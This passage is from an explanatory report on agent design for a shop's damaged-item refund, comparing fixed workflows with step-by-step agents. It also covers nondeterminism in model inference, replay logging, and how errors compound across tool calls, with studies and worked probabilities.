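Narasimhan suggests that the form makes the job more like classification than programming, and that an agent's errors build up from step to step, but acknowledges that the experiment didn't isolate either explanation. The scoring was also harder on the agent, which had to answer in text that matched Joern's output. Accepting partly overlapping answers raised its score to 35.0%, still well below the form's. More seriously, Narasimhan wrote both the questions and the code behind the form, and that code covered every question. The result shows how well a form works when somebody has anticipated what people will ask, but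 gives little evidence about questions that don't fit the form. The models also date from 2024.

A broader comparison found a smaller difference in the same direction. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written fixed workflows for 19 tasks with a step-by-step agent that had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 0.64 for correctness and the agent 0.56. A hundred tasks cost $0.70 with the workflows and $1.66 with the agent.

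The workflows scored much higher than the agent on questions about financial reports (0.75 to 0.32) and tax rules (0.50 to 0.15). But the agent scored higher on seven tasks, including retail customer service (0.56 to 0.52), the task most like Dana's refund. The researchers had spent about six weeks building and tuning the workflows, while the agent used a default prompt, so part of the workflows' advantage came from the knowledge people put into them.

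### Comparisons that favour freer designs

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when models wrote the workflows. It tested models on 650 business procedures, each with several sets of inputs (3,220 in all). In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow, including branches and loops, before seeing any inputs, and the workflow then ran without it. In the other, the model chose each action in turn. Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, by 41 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with extended reasoning. It also took about 23 times as many model calls, on average, in the three models for which the paper made this comparison.

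The score in this test averages how closely the actions matched a reference procedure and whether they changed the right records. By a stricter measure, which requires both the right changes and the right final output, Opus 5's prewritten workflows succeeded on only 32% of the inputs.

Giving the model the inputs before it wrote the workflow made almost no difference. Many of the workflows failed because they contained arguments of the wrong type or references to results that didn't exist. When models could revise their workflows after a trial run, accuracy rose by about six points. In the three models that Liu and colleagues examined more closely, 93% of the improvement came from repairing workflows that were invalid from the start. Showing these models only the errors from a check before the run achieved three quarters of the improvement.

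Kumar and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because people had tuned the workflows that won, while the ones that lost were a model's first attempt. Performance seems to depend on whether somebody tests and corrects the sequence before it is used. In a further experiment by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly revised workflows after seeing where they failed. On eight of the tasks, the best version of this method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the handwritten workflows. The 0.76 average uses the best round of revision for each task, so it somewhat overstates the method's performance.

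Replanning also helps short plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from databases and Wikipedia. Making a full plan and replanning only after a failure was about as accurate overall as working step by step, and used a third to half as many tokens. Gemini 3 Flash did markedly better with plans on some tests. When it worked step by step, it often repeated a failed search word for word. In the hardest condition, 67% of its step-by-step runs contained a repeated call, compared with 14% of its planned runs. But these tasks only read data, and a failed lookup was easy to recognise because it returned nothing. A wrong refund would be harder to spot because it still returns a confirmation.

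The largest benefit from giving agents more freedom comes from a Microsoft study, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models on the same office tasks. Some agents called tools directly, some wrote programs restricted to the same tools, and some had only a shell, a command line where they could run any code.

| Test | Model | Direct tool calls | Program over the same tools | Shell only |
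|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated software company | Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Simulated software company | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| Banking, consulting and law | Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| Banking, consulting and law | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls but were clearly more accurate in only one of the four rows. The shell was best in all four. However, the shell lets the model create actions that the list of tools doesn't include, as well as control the order. The researchers had built the list for the software company themselves, so a better one might narrow the gap.

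This extra freedom is a problem for the shop because an agent with a shell and access to the payment system could send money without going through `issue_refund`, and none of the conditions in that tool's contract would apply. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend the shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs over a fixed list of tools where security or compliance rules require such a list.

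### Products that combine fixed and free parts

Salesforce sells a hybrid called Agent Script as part of Agentforce, its platform for building business agents. The details here come from Salesforce's own description, not from a test of the product. In the previous version of Agentforce, the model made every decision, and even a simple exchange took at least three model calls. The new version, generally available since February 2026, lets a developer write one script that combines logic instructions, which run as code, with prompt instructions, which trigger a call to the model.

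Salesforce's example is a bank transfer. The script collects the two account numbers and the amount, checks the amount against a limit and fetches the balance. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false and becomes true only when every check has succeeded. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer action out of the model's list of tools. When the action appears, its arguments come from stored values, not from the model. The model talks to the customer throughout, for instance to explain that the balance is too low. The shop could hide `issue_refund` in the same way until `verify_identity` has returned a match.

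How well such a gate works depends on how the developer writes it. Salesforce warns against letting the model set the variable that opens the gate, since that would bring back the unpredictability the gate is meant to remove. The platform also doesn't close the gate after the action has run, so the model may call the action repeatedly unless the script closes the gate. The block of code that runs before the model is called runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out several times in response to one customer message.

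*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, uses a stricter division in its standard mode. The agent can draft an action and ask the customer to confirm it, but it has no tool for submitting the draft. Ordinary software submits it after the customer agrees.

A developer can also put a whole workflow behind a single tool. The shop's agent would then call `refund_damaged_item` with Dana's message, and the fixed sequence would run inside that call. The model still decides whether to start the workflow, but not what happens in it. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a workflow engine for the Model Context Protocol that runs saved sequences of tool calls without a model. Given the same saved sequence and system state, it makes the same calls every time. It finished a 67-step job with hundreds of repetitions in under 45 seconds. The paper estimates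 that an agent would have taken 30 to 60 minutes, based on one to five seconds for each model response.

### Choosing a design

The developer first needs to know how many cases follow a sequence that somebody can write down. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) says that when the stages are stable and known in advance, fixed workflows give less varied results, easier debugging and more predictable costs. The shop can sort a few hundred old complaints to see how many a fixed workflow would have passed to staff. If the share is 5%, a fixed workflow is a good choice, but at 40% the developer needs many more branches or a freer agent.

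A program is worth the overhead when many items need the same treatment, for example when comparing last month's 500 refunds with the payment records, or when the tools return far more data than the answer needs. Planning all the steps first and replanning when needed suits lookups that change nothing and whose failures are easy to see.

Step-by-step control makes sense when someone has to interpret each result before the next step is clear, as in diagnosing a fault or talking to a customer who keeps changing the request. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) concludes that the right amount of advance planning depends mostly on how uncertain the environment is, but notes that nobody has tested this cleanly. In a small comparison in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), step-by-step agents scored 59% on company-wide tasks with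 built-in failures and planners scored 32%. This fits the survey's conclusion, but the margins of error were close to 30 points on each side.

Different parts of one job can use different designs, and a good way to choose between them is by how serious a mistake would be. The shop can let a step-by-step agent talk to Dana, because the conversation is unpredictable and a clumsy reply is easy to correct. The refund follows known rules and nobody can reverse it, so it belongs in a fixed workflow that the agent can start but not rearrange.

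## What deterministic actions make predictable

The fixed refund workflow and the free conversation around it use the same deterministic tools, so determinism alone can't explain why the workflow is easier to predict. Determinism guarantees only that two runs will get the same result from every action and end in the same state if they start from the same data and request the same actions with the same arguments in the same order, and if nothing else changes the shop's records. The first action has identical inputs in both runs, so it leaves identical data for the second action, and so on.

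Because the actions are deterministic, the first difference between two runs on the same message must be either a request from the model or an outside change to the data.

| Property of a run | Does it follow from deterministic actions? |
|---|---|
| The same requests on the same data give the same results | yes, if nothing else changes the data |
| An engineer can reproduce a tool's failure | yes, with the same arguments and data |
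| The same message leads to the same requests | no |
| The identity check comes before the refund | no |
| The refund is for the right amount | no |
| The run finishes, or stays within a given cost | no |

### Separating the sources of variation

Suppose Dana's complaint leads to a €40 refund on Monday and a €43 refund when the shop reruns it on a test system on Tuesday. The model may have passed a different amount to the refund tool, a colleague may have corrected the kettle's price overnight, or the tool may add a random bonus, as one of the versions compared earlier does.

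An engineer can check the tool by calling it with the same arguments on two copies of the same data, and check the model by rerunning the agent several times, resetting the data before each run. Variation that appears only on the live system comes from changes in the world. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) also distinguishes live reruns from controlled ones, and warns that a list of canned tool responses is not enough for a controlled rerun because the agent may make a request that the list doesn't cover.

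In Khatchadourian's tests on 50 invented data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. On a task about suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS 20B sometimes used the same sequence but reached different decisions. Its eight trials agreed on the decision in only 86% of cases, even though it ran with sampling switched off and a fixed random seed.

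### Why a model varies with sampling switched off

Developers switch sampling off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. The model's output can still vary, and this variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers in the model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

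The main cause of these rounding differences is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the routines on its graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The rounding in Dana's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that a common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, was mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

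The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once the responses differ, the model is continuing from different text, so they can diverge further.

A model's answers can vary even when a request runs alone rather than in a batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found this in *BlockLock* with one default attention routine on an H100 GPU. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first.

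Rounding matters only when two options are nearly tied. If the model gives €40 a probability of 97%, a rounding difference will not make €65 the more probable choice. Qi and colleagues report that changing only the shape of the batch altered the tool call for two of 188 requests, about 1%. Differences between whole systems can have a larger effect. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changes in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation shifted one small model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

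### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the batching problem with "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All thousand answers about Feynman then matched. In a separate speed test, a thousand short responses from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

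The slowdown can be much greater in a mixed workload. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together and found that making one of them deterministic cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the slower kernels applied to the whole batch. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers are rechecked.

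*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the fast kernels and padded each batch to a fixed size during generation, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) fixed how the server chooses its kernels, which brought the time per token down to 1.04 to 1.17 times that of ordinary serving. In the same comparison, the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as ordinary serving.

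Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to accept this kind of variation. But Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to hardware, kernel version, number format or how a model is split across GPUs, so an upgrade can still change answers. A shop that rents its model over the internet also depends on the provider to offer a deterministic mode, which makes answers repeatable but not necessarily correct.

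### What a fixed function does to a model's errors

A deterministic tool can't add variation to the requests it receives. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a version of this for small changes to the input. Let g be a model that turns a message into a request, and let f be a tool that turns the request into a result. Let R be the share of inputs for which no small change alters the output. Then:

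> R(f ∘ g) ≥ R(g)

If g produces the same request for two messages, the tool f must produce the same result for both. It can also produce the same result for different requests.

The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of a model that samples. If Y and Y′ are its requests in two runs, and the tool starts from the same data each time, then P(f(Y) = f(Y′)) ≥ P(Y = Y′). With the earlier probabilities of 97% for €40 and 3% for €65, two runs make the same request with probability 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%. The table shows what four deterministic refund tools do with those requests.

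| What the tool does | Result of a €40 request | Result of a €65 request | Two runs agree | Dana gets €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the requested amount | €40 | €65 | 94.2% | 97% |
| Rejects amounts above the kettle's price | €40 | error | 94.2% | 97% |
| Looks up the kettle's price and pays that | €40 | €40 | 100% | 100% |
| Always refunds the whole order | €65 | €65 | 100% | 0% |

The first tool passes on any error in the amount the model gives it. A tool that looks up the price removes this error because the amount no longer depends on the model. A tool that always refunds the whole order would be just as consistent but always wrong, so Maloyan's result is about stability and doesn't guarantee correctness.

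The proof requires that the model and the tool are both deterministic, that the model runs first, and that the tool's result does not go back to the model. An agent's loop breaks the last condition, because each result affects the model's next request. The inequality therefore applies to one request and its result, but not to a whole run. In the fixed refund workflow, it applies to everything after the model has picked the damaged item, because only ordinary code runs after that.

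### From 390,625 sequences to eight

The shop's agent has five tools, all of them deterministic. If a run has eight steps and the model can request any tool at each step, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible sequences, before counting different arguments.

In 192,032 of these sequences, nearly half, the agent requests a refund before any identity check. (Neither action appears in 3⁸ = 6,561 of the sequences, and the refund comes first in half of the rest.) A good model would never produce most of these sequences, and the refund contract would block the early payments. But the agent would then continue from an error message, and nobody can test everything it might do next.

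A state machine lists the allowed steps and what may follow each one. This one handles the same refund and allows the customer a second try at the PIN:

| State | What runs | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | go to 2 | pass to staff |
| 2 | `verify_identity` | go to 3 | try once more, then pass to staff |
| 3 | `get_order` | go to 4 | pass to staff |
| 4 | the model picks the damaged item | go to 5 | pass to staff |
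| 5 | `issue_refund` | go to 6 | pass to staff |
| 6 | `send_email` | finish | pass to staff |

The run ends if the customer lookup fails or the PIN fails twice. If the PIN matches on the first or second try, the run has five possible endings in each case. That makes 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 paths, which use only eight different sequences of tools. The shop can write a test for each path, and because the tools are deterministic, repeating a test with the same data and the same answer from the model gives the same result.

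The state machine guarantees that no path reaches the refund without a matching PIN, whatever the model does. This would hold even if the refund tool added a random bonus. The 12 tests don't show how often the model picks the wrong item in state 4. The shop needs many sample complaints to measure that.

### Recording a run and resuming it

To replay a run, the harness has to record everything its code can't recompute. *AgentRewind* (2026) writes one record for every model call and tool call. For a model call, it saves the messages, settings, tool descriptions and response. For a tool call, it saves the name, arguments, result and any error. The harness also has to log any times and random numbers the code uses.

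A log can be useless for answering later questions if it leaves something out. In Khatchadourian's experiment, the software rewrote some logs with empty tool results, so nobody could use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the agent's answers.

Some systems use such a log to resume a run after a crash, which engineers call durable execution. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes how one such product does this. For Dana's refund, it would work as follows:

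1. Ordinary code runs the agent's loop. Each model call or tool call is a separate "activity", and Temporal saves its result in an event history.
2. The server crashes after the refund but before the email.
3. Another server runs the loop's code again from the beginning. Whenever the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the saved result instead of running it again. The model therefore makes no new choices, and Dana gets no second refund.
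4. When the saved results run out, the code continues normally and sends the email.

Replay works only if the loop's code is deterministic. In Temporal's example, a program draws a random number to decide whether to wait. It draws 84 in the original run and waits, but draws 14 during the replay and skips the wait. The program no longer matches its history, so the replay can't continue. Model calls can vary because they are activities, and the replay uses their saved results.

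The refund still needs its request key because the server could crash after the payment but before Temporal has saved the result.

### What a replay can test

Replaying Dana's correct run a thousand times will give €40 every time, because the log supplies the model's answers. These replays don't measure how often the model would request €65 in new runs. Nakajima (2026) makes the same point in *The Log is the Agent* about a system built around replay, where rereading an existing log is deterministic but running the agent again is not.

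A replay can, however, test new code against an old mistake. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays the model's recorded request and runs the new version of the tool on it. In one of its six test cases, an agent used an order's number as the refund amount. The test fails with the original tool and passes once the tool has a cap on refunds. The method distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code in all six cases. Replaying the tool's recorded result as well could not distinguish them, because the new code never ran.

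Chawla and Koul wrote the cases and repairs themselves and used simulated models, so their results show that the method works but not how many faults it would find in practice. Recorded cases are good for keeping known mistakes from returning, but they are a poor way to find new ones. When Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, the tests detected 51 of them. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because each recording contains only one input.

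### The objection that determinism makes systems brittle

IBM's *Flexible by design, reliable by proof* calls deterministic automation "brittle by design". A program that depends on a particular screen layout breaks when the layout changes, and a workflow stalls when it receives unexpected input. These failures happen because the sequence of steps is fixed and has no branch for the new situation. A step-by-step agent can use the same deterministic tools and still adapt to an error such as `ORDER_ARCHIVED`.

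Letting a model choose the steps doesn't guarantee flexibility either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions as separate properties. An agent can lack both, for example if its choices vary from run to run and it fails when a tool returns its fields in a different order.

IBM recommends combining fixed and free parts, as the shop does. A fixed sequence can also have a fallback. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that replays a recorded series of tool calls with new values, checks the preconditions, and uses a separate procedure to handle failures.

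A fallback helps only if something detects the failure. If the order system starts listing prices without tax, the refund workflow will underpay every customer and report no errors. This is where the objection to deterministic code is strongest, because a mistake in the code affects every case of the same kind. But a single test with a known order would reveal this error, while a model that requests the wrong amount 3% of the time has a 54% chance of completing 20 test runs without a mistake.

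## How errors arise and spread through a chain of actions

A 3% chance of requesting the wrong amount applies to a single choice. A run contains several, and the model makes each one after reading the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to others.

### Six kinds of error

Each kind of error in the table has one version that the shop's code catches, mostly because of the refund contract, and another that runs without an error message.

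| Error | Caught by the code | Runs silently |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | requests `cancel_order`, which doesn't exist | refunds the kettle although Dana asked for a new one |
| Wrong argument | asks for €65 for the kettle alone | lists the cups instead of the kettle and refunds €25 |
| Skipped action | requests a refund with no identity check | never sends the email |
| Ignored result | asks for €45, a price Dana mentioned, after the lookup returned €40 | emails Dana about a refund after the refund tool returned `ORDER_ARCHIVED` |
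| Invented result | makes up an order number, and `get_order` finds nothing | promises the money by Friday, though no tool returned a date |
| Wrong order | requests the refund before the identity check | sends the confirmation email before a refund that then fails |

When the code catches an error, the model can try something else, but if an error goes undetected, later steps treat its result as fact. If the agent refunds the cups by mistake, the order record shows a €25 refund and the email confirms it. When Dana writes again, the next agent reads that the shop has already dealt with her complaint.

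*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how common some of these errors are. In 750 of its tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model probably remembered from training. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common error was failing to make a valid tool call, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks. Apart from two older Llama models, the models ignored the returned value in fewer than 6% of tasks. No model added invented data in more than 2.5% of tasks. Each task was a single question, so the proportions may differ in longer runs.

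*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) divides argument errors into missing arguments, wrong values and wrong times, such as a request for last week's orders instead of yesterday's. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test in which models tended to fill in missing arguments with plausible values instead of asking the user.

### If a single error ruins the run

Suppose that each action is right with probability p, whatever happened before it, and that one wrong action makes the whole run fail. Two actions are both right with probability p × p, and t actions are all right with probability

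> P(success) = pᵗ

To find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

> horizon length = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step accuracy | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 34 steps | less than 1 step |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 69 steps | 1 step |
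| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 693 steps | 10 steps |

Dana's refund takes five actions, so with 98% accuracy per action, about one such complaint in ten goes wrong. To cut that to one in a hundred, the shop needs 99.8% accuracy per action.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula more optimistically, to show that an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks tiny on a test of single actions, makes the horizon ten times as long.

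The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a run, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. Real agents violate all three, which can make long runs succeed more or less often than pᵗ predicts.

### Errors that fall on the same cases

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, explains why errors are rarely independent. If the agent puts a product in the wrong category, it is likely to get the tax rate and the exemptions wrong too. The study notes that the success rate of a whole chain can therefore be higher or lower than the product of the step accuracies.

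If each of 20 steps has an average accuracy of 98%, anywhere from 60% to 98% of runs can succeed, depending on how the errors are distributed. The rate is 98% if all the errors fall on the same 2% of complaints, perhaps because those customers write in a language the model handles badly. It is 60% if no run ever contains more than one error, because the errors then spoil 20 × 2% = 40% of runs. The formula's 67% is near the bottom of this range.

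A developer who knows only the average accuracy of each action can't calculate the success rate of the chain, because that rate also depends on whether errors cluster. Finding that out requires complete runs of the chain.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Accuracy can also fall during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total.

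Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right.

A model's accuracy could fall during a conversation because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

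Larger models, those with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest this happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. This may be because their training rewarded correct results rather than likely text, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. For models without this mode, showing only the most recent turns helped. Telling models to recheck their earlier total had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

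The running sum is much simpler than an agent's work, and nothing in the conversation indicated that a total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent tests that were more realistic, and judged that 20% to 48% looked like self-conditioning. That is weaker evidence, because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as being unable to come up with an alternative.

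### When the record contains a failed call

An error message can make a small model more likely to repeat the call that failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this effect in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the harness recorded the call and its error message.

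Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's exact text accounted for 83% of it, so a clearer error message could not have reduced it much. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call's text with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

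Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing a failed attempt from the context before trying again. If attempts at a set of software repairs had been independent, at least one of three would have succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the actual figure was 81.2%. Yang attributes the difference to failed attempts left in the context. Differences in difficulty between repairs would also produce a gap, since an agent will fail all three attempts at a repair that is too hard for it.

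In Gumaan's tests, clearing the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The models always chose the most probable continuation, so they made the same failed choice again when given the context from before the failure. A harness can avoid both problems by removing the failed call but keeping a description of what went wrong. Nobody has shown that current large models need this, and the results with thinking models suggest that they may need it less.

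### Correct histories compared with the model's own runs

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, tried to measure how much damage an early error does. In their tasks, the model had to choose a tool according to whether the last result was odd or even, then pass that result to the tool. Each tool changed the number by a formula the model couldn't see. The researchers scored every step twice, once with a correct history and once with the history from the model's own run.

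The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Steps in the task | Number of tasks | Accuracy with a correct history | Accuracy in the model's own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.692 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.600 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 65 | 0.572 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.543 | 0.174 |

At six steps, the model's own mistakes seem to have reduced its accuracy by almost 70%, but much of this drop comes from the scoring rule. After the model chooses one wrong tool, its number differs from the one in the answer key, and it can't work out the expected number because the formulas are hidden. Across all the models, none of the 869 steps that followed an error counted as correct.

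The simple formula assumes no recovery after an error. With an accuracy of p = 0.572, it predicts 0.215, the average of p, p², …, p⁶, which is not far above the measured 0.179.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same responses, giving credit whenever the model continued correctly from its own previous number, even if that number was wrong. By this measure, an earlier error made later steps 15% less likely to be right for Llama and 32% less likely for another small model, allam-2-7b. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%.

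The other three models had at most 28 tasks of any length, and they made few errors. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps, so its results can't show how an error would have affected it. The study is therefore better evidence about scoring than about how errors spread in strong agents.

The shop would face the same scoring problem. Suppose the agent reads order 7791 by mistake, notices that it contains no kettle, and then reads 7719. A test that compares its trace with one reference sequence would mark the run as wrong from the second lookup on, although Dana gets the right refund. A test that gives credit for each sensible next step could score a failed run too highly, because an agent can proceed sensibly from the wrong order to the wrong payment. The shop needs to check the final state of its records as well.

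### Errors that agents repair

Agents recover from many mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and used desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps, though a few repairs took up to 78.

The repair rate depended on the model and the task. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. In a separate set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 repaired 33%.

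The simple model can allow for this. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the accuracy that matters is

> p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5, p′ is 0.99. The chance of success over 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%, and the number of steps at which that chance falls to 50% roughly doubles, from 34 to 69.

However, repairing every error doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none, so an unrepaired error doesn't always make the task fail.

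After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 52% of all errors in the study. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier repair helped. Another possible reason is that some types are easier to repair, so an agent that repairs one error of that type will probably repair another.

These results seem to conflict with self-conditioning, but the agents had feedback that the models adding up numbers did not. An agent that types a city into the wrong box can see on the screen that the search hasn't worked. Silent errors in the shop are more like those in the running sum. Most of the agents Duan and colleagues studied could also go back and click something else. If Dana's agent notices a wrong card refund one step later, it can tell someone, but it can't get the money back.

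### Failure rates on longer tasks

Researchers have also tried to use success rates on whole tasks to infer how failures build up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human working time, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of actions.

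In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, it has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. This is the continuous version of pᵗ. Such an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

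The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, and Ord suggested that this might be because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve to the data, the Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and declines as the task goes on if k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that k was below 1 for every model. It was around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often at every task length, but their k had hardly changed.

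For a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate s follows from the 50% horizon:

> Tₛ = T₅₀ × ( ln(s) / ln(0.5) )^(1/k)

The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
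| 99% horizon | about 9 minutes | about half a minute |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon but only one has a declining hazard, that agent is more reliable on very long tasks but must fail more often early on. It is therefore less reliable on short tasks, where companies are most likely to need 99% success.

The data don't show which estimate of the 99% horizon is right. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or roughly ten minutes in this example. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

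The declining hazard also doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 20% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk is 10.5% in the first hour. By the eleventh, it is only about 3% among the runs that haven't failed, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed.

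A refund takes a person a few minutes, and the curves differ most for tasks of that length. The shop therefore can't work out its failure rate from a published 50% horizon and has to count failures on its own complaints.

### The claim that error grows only linearly

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict this in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They claim to have shown that error grows at most linearly in agents that use the Model Context Protocol, ruling out exponential failure.

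Each response gets a distortion score between 0 and 1 for how far it departs from the correct facts, and the scores are added up. The total for T responses can't exceed T, so the definition itself limits growth to linear. Even an agent that got every response completely wrong would show linear growth.

The theorem concerns how much this total varies. Its proof uses a martingale, here a running forecast of the final total that changes as each response arrives but has no predictable drift. If the influence of each response on later ones fades quickly enough, one more response can change the forecast only by a limited amount, so the final total rarely exceeds its average by more than a multiple of √T. Self-conditioning is a reason to doubt that this influence fades quickly enough in some models.

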